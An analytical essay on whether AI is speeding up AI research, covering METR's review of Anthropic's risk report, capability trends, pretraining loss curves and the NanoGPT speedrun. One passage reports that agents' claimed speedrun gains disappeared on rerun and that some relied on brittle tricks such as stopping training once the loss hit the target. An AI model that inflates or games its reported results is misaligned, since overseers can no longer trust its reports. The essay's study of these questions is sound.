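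In the April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered AI well short of doubling its overall pace. By its second risk report, on August 14, it considered AI much closer to doing so. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic now described its research as significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently than before. One reason, according to a cybersecurity blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), was that models now did so well on Anthropic's best tests that the tests were no longer informative.

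Anthropic showed METR a private version of that report, in which the company was less sure that the factor was below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

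Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.3. Outsiders didn't learn how close the estimate was to 2 until twelve weeks later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

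Mowshowitz cites figures from two later system cards: at least 1.5x from the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7x from a card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models. Cotra notes that in the first week of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Some of this rise may come from changes in what Anthropic was estimating. The August statement was about research, while the Haiku card's 1.7x describes how much Anthropic's capability trend had steepened, whatever the cause. If research supplies two thirds of progress, doubling the speed of research makes overall progress about 1.67 times as fast, so those two estimates may agree. The February estimate is harder to reconcile with them. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 20% overall speedup requires a researcher uplift of about 1.6x, while doubling the speed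 of research requires about 3.5x. Uplift would have had to more than double in about five months, but code per engineer rose by only about 40% between the first and second quarters. Either Amodei's offhand February figure was too low, or AI had begun to help with much more than code.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny. It also examined data on headcount and on how much employees used AI. Anthropic supplied measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model.

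Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had measured.

One useful piece of information was the date each model became available to most employees. Charting models by that date avoids the distortion that delayed releases cause in public charts, and it includes models that Anthropic never sells. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had disclosed one such model, Model 2, in August and had no plans to release it.

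*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reported that METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, though, mostly for data analysis. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

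Anthropic had reasons to want either a high or a low estimate. It was preparing to sell shares, and in September Amodei had publicly called on the industry to slow down, a request that is more urgent if progress is speeding up. But if AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, that would cross a threshold in the company's own safety policy. METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, so these motives could affect the result mainly through what Anthropic chose to show METR.

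### Has the trend really doubled?

The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, AECI. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. The new rate is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15.

| Version of the analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
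| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range, from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, comes from changing the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Lewis's objection about unequal units applies here. If many tasks are about equally difficult, a model that improves a little passes many of them at once, and an index that assumes an even spread of difficulty will show a large jump.

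METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the scores whether the right number is 1.1 or 2.9. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest and most important scores the least reliable. And Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal.

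Even so, most of METR's team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or near 3 times. Since AECI alone is consistent with such different speedups, the judgment must rest heavily on METR's other evidence, most of which readers can't see.

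### Public models and unreleased ones

With only Anthropic's public models on the chart, one can argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview system card, said that if extra computing power had caused the jump, progress might slow again with later models, though perhaps to a pace still faster than before the jump.

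The unreleased models don't show such a fall. When METR added them, the estimate rose to 1.9x, from 1.7x in the Haiku card, and Mowshowitz thinks they make the single-jump account untenable. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concludes more broadly that outsiders can see AI progress accelerating only if they include internal models.

The new points add less information than you might expect from their number. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score within 1.6 to 1.7 points of them, a gap equal to about three weeks of progress at the new pace. dprkay thinks each unreleased model is a different version of the same underlying model as its public counterpart. If so, these two points confirm the scores of models already on the chart more than they extend the trend.

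dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump followed by a moderately steeper slope fits quite well. In that version, progress after Mythos Preview is 1.63 times as fast as before it. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from an early version of the model gives 1.69. A rough calculation also shows how much the jump matters. Anthropic had put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend. If those points were a one-time gain, a year's progress of 29 points shrinks to about 23, or 1.5 times the old pace.

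METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This seems to rule out a jump from a larger model, which would undermine the likeliest explanation of the Mythos result. But dprkay suggests that METR and this explanation could both be right if Mythos Preview was on Anthropic's long-run trend for training compute and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. Growth in compute would then not have sped up, but Mythos Preview would still have used far more compute than the models released around the same time. METR's data on training compute could confirm this, but Anthropic has not published them.

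The Opus models have been gaining about 35 points a year, faster than the overall trend. They can't keep that up without overtaking the larger Mythos models. dprkay guesses that they are catching up, partly because Anthropic can train them on Mythos outputs. That extra speed would end once they caught up, so a trend line through both families may exaggerate the lasting change.

dprkay's overall view is that METR is right about the current pace but that the doubling is recent, with something closer to 1.5x for much of 2026. All of this comes from one person's redrawing of a chart with few points and wide error bars, and dprkay allows that the apparent changes may be noise. Still, a rise from 1.5x to 2x is what growing AI help should produce, whereas a sudden doubling in October 2025 is not.

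### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. That is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, its pace has risen by 100%, and AI would account for 80 percentage points of that rise. AI alone would therefore have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

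The 80% is METR's subjective judgment, not a calculation. METR reached it partly by elimination, after examining Anthropic's training compute and ruling out faster growth there. METR believed that factors other than AI probably played a large role when the trend first steepened in late 2025, but that AI help accounted for most of the extra speed by October 2026.

The interviews suggest how AI might have had this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. This fits Kwa's assumption that researchers use code in place of other work when code takes less effort to write. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". The 80% is therefore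 an estimate of how much AI helps people.

Other interviews are evidence against a share that high. One researcher said hiring was probably the largest factor behind the speedup, and by dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention hiring. Another favored an explanation that didn't involve AI, which Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share. METR writes that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

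METR's account, in which other factors started the acceleration and AI now sustains it, also depends on a coincidence. The other factors must have faded at about the rate that AI help grew, or the trend would have changed slope again. This could have happened, because a change in training methods tends to stop adding to progress within a year or two. It would be hard to detect on a chart that one steeper line fits reasonably well, but a single cause that began in October 2025 and still continues would produce the same pattern.

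The table shows what different combinations of overall pace and AI share would require of Anthropic's researchers under Greenblatt's formula.

| Overall pace, compared with before | AI's share of the increase | Speedup due to AI | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 80% | 1.24x | 1.7x |
| 2 times | 50% | 1.5x | 2.8x |
| 2 times | 80% | 1.8x | 4.2x |
| 3 times | 80% | 2.6x | 9.3x |

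On METR's central figures, the uplift would have to be about 4x, more than the 1.5x to 3x estimated from code counts for the second quarter. The two are compatible, because Anthropic's code output grew fivefold in the third quarter and some of the new code must have been useful. Cotra's figure of around 10x, which allows for ideas getting harder to find, is closer to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in October. But the 12x comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treats it as very loose evidence.

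Extra chips for experiments make it harder to say how much of the gain is due to AI. METR's published conclusion about compute concerns training runs, not experiments. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because its researchers had become faster, some people would credit AI with the whole gain, but under Tadepalli's accounting AI gets less than half the credit. Without knowing how METR treated those chips, we can't tell whether it disagrees with Tadepalli about the facts or only about how to assign credit.

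### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

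The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, each of which bears on a dispute that public data have not settled. Estimates of algorithmic progress would show whether Anthropic's methods are improving faster, without relying on benchmarks. Details of bottlenecks would help show to what extent speeding up researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing. METR also did not publish separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, which would help test whether a change in one training method explains the speedup.

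Readers can therefore see on METR's chart that AECI rose faster, but they can't check the scores themselves, the judgment that progress has doubled, or the 80%. METR says readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds as well. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

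The stated reason is plausible, because competitors would want to copy a method that doubles a company's pace, and a safety-minded company would not want it to spread. But the same reason would apply to nearly any evidence strong enough to settle the question, so future assessments on these terms would probably also leave readers unable to settle it. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but he wants Congress to obtain the full version and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company.

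Anthropic also ended one part of the investigation midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about how the company divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work.

### Who found it convincing

The assessment changed the minds of several people who had followed the question closely. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, which is about what an uplift of 1.5x to 2x would produce. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, and he was surprised mainly that they hadn't. The team's low expectations make its assessment modestly more credible, because they were less likely to bias it toward seeing a speedup.

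Cotra calls it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and METR's 80% easily meets that condition. It is less certain that Anthropic meets the condition on speed, because the policy compares the current pace with the fastest that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, while METR compares it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace was 20% above that average, a doubling by METR's measure would be a speedup of about 1.7 times by the policy's. Anthropic can also meet the condition by expecting to reach the required pace soon, and it came close to saying that it does in its statement to investors.

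Davidson takes METR's findings at face value and concludes that AI speeds up research much more than he had realized. In an earlier version of the essay, he attributed part of the faster progress to AI becoming easier to improve, for instance through reinforcement learning, rather than to greater research effort. He argues that doubts about AI's role don't make the acceleration less important, because if AI didn't cause it, the same research effort now produces more progress than expected.

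The most developed objection comes from nostalgebraist, who suggests that Anthropic's speedup is the same one OpenAI had in 2024, arriving late. Epoch AI's public index shows the break in late 2025 without AECI or any unreleased models, so the unreleased models matter more for showing whether Anthropic's speedup has continued than for showing that it happened. nostalgebraist also points out that the industry's best models are not improving at four times the original rate, as they would be if the whole industry had sped up twice.

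METR's view of late 2025 is compatible with this, since METR also thinks other factors mattered a lot then. The two views differ on what keeps the pace up now. dprkay notes that reinforcement learning already seems to take a very large share of training compute and may have no room to double again. If so, Anthropic's slope should fall back during 2027 unless AI help makes up the difference.

Outside testers could check part of this sooner. The public index has been rising by about 15 points a year for the industry's best models. Anthropic's models should pull ahead by more than a point a month if they keep gaining 29 points a year, competitors don't speed up, and the two scales are comparable. If Anthropic were only catching up, its progress would slow once it drew level.

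## Does the recent drop in pretraining loss come from AI help?

Benchmarks can't easily settle the dispute about Anthropic's pace, because the result depends on which tests an index includes and how analysts scale them. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published data on pretraining loss, a measure that needs no benchmark tasks. It is a model's average error in predicting unseen text, measured before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than it did before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, takes this as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating.

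### How loss works

A language model gives a probability to each token, or piece of text, that might come next. To calculate the loss, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, you look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a 60% chance has a loss of 0.51. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

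In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict text, and that later techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's figures because he wants AI companies to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards, even though the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands.

Loss also has an expected path, which benchmark scores lack. Researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to many training runs, and a common form is

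L = E + B × C^(−α)

L is the loss, and C is effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. B and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in C removes the same fraction of the loss above E. If effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate, loss should therefore fall by slightly less each year, so steady growth can't explain a fall that speeds up.

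### OpenAI's 13 models

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two connected straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that OpenAI's best-predicting models gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. According to Techkoll, other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten.

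The later line is fitted to at most eight models, since GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 all came before the break. OpenAI released the later models within about nine months, and some may share a pretraining run, which would leave fewer independent points. METR excluded an unreleased internal model with an even lower loss from the fit.

Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. So the first part of the 2026 drop only brought newer models to a level OpenAI had already reached 14 months earlier by training a bigger model.

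### Could the measurement be at fault?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out code.

He also notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method produces 5% fewer tokens from the same code, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the code equally well will have a loss about 5% higher. Without a correction, the chart would understate the progress made in 2024. The early line would be too flat and the ratio of seven too high, but the drop in 2026 would still be real.

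Changes in training data could affect the later line. A model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, will predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily improving at anything else. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) scored models on simple benchmarks instead of using loss on a fixed dataset. It compared training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Its training runs used about a hundred-millionth of the computing power that Greenblatt guessed for Mythos Preview, so the proportions may differ at OpenAI. But if data matter anywhere near this much, a change in the data mix could explain a good part of the drop. Measuring the same 13 models on other kinds of text would help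 to show how much.

### Too large and too early for AI help alone

If Greenblatt's formula for overall progress also applies to pretraining, making loss fall seven times as fast would require a researcher uplift of nearly 70x. Even the lowest ratio, four, would require about 22x. The highest figure from any AI company's staff is 12x, from Anthropic's emoji polls in October 2026.

The drop also began too early for AI help to explain it. dprkay guesses that better methods take three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in later stages of training. The largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI must have started training a model released in February 2026 by about the autumn of 2025, using methods it had tested before that. At that time, METR's second trial was finding small and uncertain gains from AI tools, and Amodei estimated that the total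 speedup from coding models at Anthropic was about 5%.

Neither argument rules out a smaller contribution from AI help, especially to the newest models. OpenAI could have trained GPT-6.2 in the middle of 2026, when its researchers had much better agents. If AI help had doubled the pace by then, something else would still have to explain the remaining factor of 3.5.

### Two years of gains at once

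The drop may instead come from OpenAI catching up after its pretraining stalled. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as the result of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI applied two years of improvements that people had already found, then used the computing power it had meanwhile built up for several larger training runs. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2, which is long enough for another full-size run.

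gw isn't certain of this explanation but considers it the null hypothesis, the ordinary account that a more dramatic one has to beat, and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

The scaling law supports gw. Suppose that since February 2026 OpenAI's training compute has grown fourfold a year and its methods have become three times as efficient each year, both at the low end of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Effective compute would then have grown 12-fold a year. The slope of the loss curve is proportional to the logarithm of that growth. Before the break the slope was one seventh as steep, which implies that effective compute was growing only about 1.4-fold a year. That is very slow for a leading AI company and consistent with a long stall. If effective compute had instead been growing 12-fold a year before the break, it would have had to grow about 36 million-fold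 a year afterward.

The calculation doesn't rule out AI help. If AI had doubled the pace after February, effective compute would have grown 144-fold a year, and the estimate for earlier growth would still be only about twofold. With or without AI help, the main thing to explain is why loss fell so slowly before 2026.

Model size probably matters too. Willison (2026) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI as saying that size explains much of the variation in performance among the company's models. The last public model on the chart, GPT-6.2 Astra, belongs to OpenAI's largest size class. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show whether the newer models are better than their compute predicts.

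*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. He therefore probably doesn't think AI had already caused most of the 2026 drop.

### What the next models should show

On METR's fitted lines, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.16 between February 2024 and November 2026, an average of about 0.06 a year. If delayed gains explain all of the recent drop, that average is a rough estimate of OpenAI's normal pace. The table compares what each explanation predicts.

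| Explanation | OpenAI's loss during 2027 | Another sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed gains | falls by about 0.06 or less, once OpenAI has used up the backlog | little or no bend at companies that didn't stall |
| Larger training runs | falls quickly only while compute keeps growing unusually fast | newer models are no better than their training compute predicts |
| Training data more like OpenAI's code | slows when the data mix stops changing | a smaller bend on other kinds of text |
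| Growing AI help | keeps falling by 0.156 or more | newer models increasingly beat what their training compute predicts |

If the steep line continued through 2027, loss at the end of that year would be about 0.1 lower than at the normal pace. That difference is larger than OpenAI's improvement between 2022 and February 2026 on the fitted lines, so a few new base models should be enough to distinguish the two paces. The internal model shows that loss was still falling in November, but gw's account also allows for several increases in scale, so one more good model isn't evidence against it.

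### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss curve is a useful comparison because Anthropic doesn't seem to have stalled as OpenAI did. Anthropic's chief science officer published the curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and METR then updated its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies tested their models on different text, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not their levels or slopes.

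Pretraining loss therefore seems to have started falling faster at both companies in 2026, with a much larger change at OpenAI, where progress had stalled. Delayed gains would explain that difference, but not why Anthropic's loss would fall faster at all. If Anthropic's speedup is real, the two companies may share a cause. AI help is a reasonable candidate, since staff at both were starting to use much more capable agents, but new chips or better training data could also have reached both at about the same time. The timing could also be a coincidence, because Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a larger model, that spring, and larger models usually have lower loss.

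Anthropic's loss curve is weak evidence against nostalgebraist's suggestion that the company's recent speedup is only the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning. Kaplan writes that this kind of training greatly raised scores on measures such as the ECI but hardly changed loss. If it were the whole explanation, Anthropic's loss should have kept falling at its old rate. Instead, loss appears to have started falling faster, which weakly suggests that pretraining improved faster as well. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster, so better methods or data are the likelier source, though we can't tell from the curve whether people or AI found them.

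### What loss misses

Models can improve a lot without any change in pretraining loss. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are ECI points, the difference is about a year and a half of progress at the industry's recent rate. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

In 2026, OpenAI's loss dropped sharply while the ECI and METR's capability index stayed on trend. In their December 5 note for METR, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use long outputs. Both indexes let models vary how many tokens they use, so either ability can raise a score. According to Techkoll, the balance between these abilities has changed over time in OpenAI's models. From 2024 to 2025, the models could have improved mainly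 by reasoning better at length, while their loss stayed flat. In 2026, better prediction could have become the main source of improvement as gains from longer reasoning slowed, which would have kept both indexes on trend.

If that is right, the bend in OpenAI's loss reflects a change in the source of its progress more than a change in its overall pace. Conversely, if AI helps researchers mainly by building practice problems for reinforcement learning or by improving the tools that agents use, loss will barely move, however large the speedup.

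## Do public records of research results show an AI speedup?

Public contests and databases often show who found each improvement, which a company's loss curve doesn't. Their entries usually have a date, a description and a contributor's name, so anyone can check whether results came faster once agents became useful, and how many came from agents. The contest closest to AI research is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible.

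### How the speedrun works

Every contestant trains a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips, using the same collection of web text. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on text it hasn't seen, and the shortest training time wins. Contestants can change nearly everything else, including the model's design, the low-level code that runs on the chips, and the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the model as it learns. They started from a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each record is a public change to shared code, so the next contestant can build on it.

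The first training time, in May 2024, was 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut it to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup. In April, METR (2026) classified each record by how original its idea was and where the idea came from. Techniques that contestants took straight from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted techniques sped it up by another factor of 3.0, and new inventions by a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records, the Muon optimizer, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, such as Kimi K2.

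The official history credits AI agents with four of the 77 records, each alongside a person. All four agents were specialized research systems, not general coding assistants like Claude Code. They mostly tuned settings and made low-level code more efficient, and METR rated none of their ideas as deep. But one agent, Station, found that the compiled code was silently ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

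*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the gain from every record since January 2025. The four agent records cut the time by 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.5% and 1.3%, or about 3.8% together. The time fell by 46% between the first of these and the 77th record. Agents therefore account for 9% of the records in that period and about 6% of the speedup (on a logarithmic scale).

### Did the record fall faster once agents joined?

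| Date | Record time | How contestants got there |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | starting point |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | mostly known techniques |
| August 2025 | a little under 3 minutes | few gains |
| April 2026 | 81 seconds | dozens of small gains, the largest about 5% |
| October 2026, before Brunborg's record | 39.9 seconds | more small gains, then one of 41% |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds | one gain of 83% |

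Progress sped up in late 2025, at about the time agents joined. After months with little change, the record time began to halve roughly every seven months. But the records set by agents reduced the time by far too little to explain this. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes that helped bring the time down to 2 minutes 20 seconds in 2025, ranging from better use of chip memory to removing a layer from the model.

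A few enthusiasts could have caused the faster progress. In a July note, METR (2026) reports that ten of the 38 people who had contributed by April 2026 account for 90% of the total speedup. METR interviewed two prolific contestants for the note, one of whom started in September or October 2025 and tried something most days until December. METR also considers it conceivable that progress sped up because people used AI without crediting it.

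The record time kept halving at about the same rate until October 2026, when Brunborg made training six times as fast with one idea. A small model learns little from a passage it sees only once or twice, and web text is full of such passages. Brunborg used the computer's idle CPUs to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as extra input and learns how much weight to give them. On a passage from *Moby-Dick* and a few similar ones, this cut the loss, which had been between 3.4 and 4.6, to below 0.2.

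A trend line that includes this record bends sharply, but most of the bend comes from a single idea, which Brunborg wrote up as an individual's work. Contestants can use coding agents without crediting them, so we can't tell from the record how much AI contributed.

### Agents working alone

METR's July note also covers agents that attempted the speedrun by themselves. Each started from the 78th record, with 32 chips and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. The gains that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported disappeared when METR reran their code. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, equal to one or two typical human contributions.

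The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of that speedup. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the loss reached the target. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models than the changes people usually make.

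Agents have improved quickly, though. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) found that models such as o3-mini struggled to reproduce known records even with a detailed explanation of the code changes. A newer comparison, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. Fable 5 worked for almost nine days and GPT-5.5 for about one, but Fable 5 was already well ahead after its first 24 hours.

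In an earlier experiment, the AI company Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed fresh human records to keep improving.

### What the speedrun can't show

The speedrun is tiny compared with the training of a leading model, so ideas that work in it may not carry over. Muon did carry over, but Brunborg's hints may matter much less to a large model, which can memorize more of its training text. A small contest can also undervalue good ideas. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* describes research that found new algorithms save more computing power as models get larger.

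Agents' training data may also contain the answers. When METR started agents from the 12th record, it found that their training data included later solutions. Starting from the latest record avoids this, but the training data may still include the papers that inspire the next record.

Failed attempts don't appear in the history. Contestants told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and one put about 20 hours into a dead end while working on a single record. The teams behind the four agent records didn't disclose how much computing power they had used or how many runs had failed, so readers can't tell whether an agent found its 1% improvement on the first try or after a thousand.

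### Discovery rates in three fields

In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public counts of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to check whether the pace of discovery changed around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analyzed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that errors probably remain.

Cybersecurity had sped up the most. The table shows how many security flaws four software projects or companies disclosed, with the 2026 figures converted to a yearly rate.

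| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times | 1% |

Many of the new finds are minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws marked as AI finds, 12 had the lowest severity rating. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws disclosed rose by 45%, but the number that attackers are known to have exploited rose by only 10%, although exploitation can come months or years after disclosure. At Firefox and Microsoft, AI gets credit for too few flaws to explain the increase. Either people didn't mention the AI they used, or fear of AI attacks led companies to search harder by every method.

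Mathematics has probably sped up too, but the measures are poor. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers on the preprint site arXiv in July 2026, about twice the monthly average for 2025. More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers on arXiv didn't seem to contain more theorems, figures or tables than before.

Lists of famous open problems avoid this difficulty because mathematicians chose the problems in advance. By August, AI had helped solve all or part of three problems on the five lists that METR checked. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which a mathematician and Claude Fable disproved in three or more dimensions. METR considered these three results weak evidence of a speedup.

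METR found no clear speedup in any of seven series on algorithms. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and its developers credited a language model in only one change. Gurobi, a commercial program that solves problems such as scheduling, became at best 13% faster in 2024 terms and 0.6% faster in its 2025 release. An AI agent cut the record time for training a small image classifier by 23%, but people had made gains that large before.

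METR was puzzled by this because in January a team using a simple model and little computing power had beaten the best known results on all five optimization problems it tried. The speedrun was one of the seven series, and with its autumn records it now shows a clear break. But its largest gain came from Brunborg's hints, and AI's contribution to that gain is unknown.

### From checkable problems to AI research

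METR suggests several reasons why some fields sped up more than others. AI may be better at some kinds of problems, and some of the data may be too poor to show a change. Spending also differs. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of Mythos Preview use for finding and fixing security flaws, while METR values all the human labor that went into the speedrun through April 2026 at about $250,000.

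How hard an idea is to check also matters. An agent can propose thousands of possible security flaws and run the program to find the few that are real. Checking a speedrun idea takes several training runs of a minute or two each. But a company may not know whether a new pretraining method works on its largest models until it has spent millions of dollars on computing power.

Good judgment is more valuable when tests are expensive. Suppose an agent's ideas cost $1 each and one in 100 works, while a researcher's ideas cost $1,000 each and one in ten works. If a test costs $10, the agent finds a working idea for about $1,100 and the researcher for about $10,100. If a test costs $1 million, the agent needs about $100 million per working idea and the researcher about $10 million. In this example, the agent is cheaper only when a test costs less than $110.

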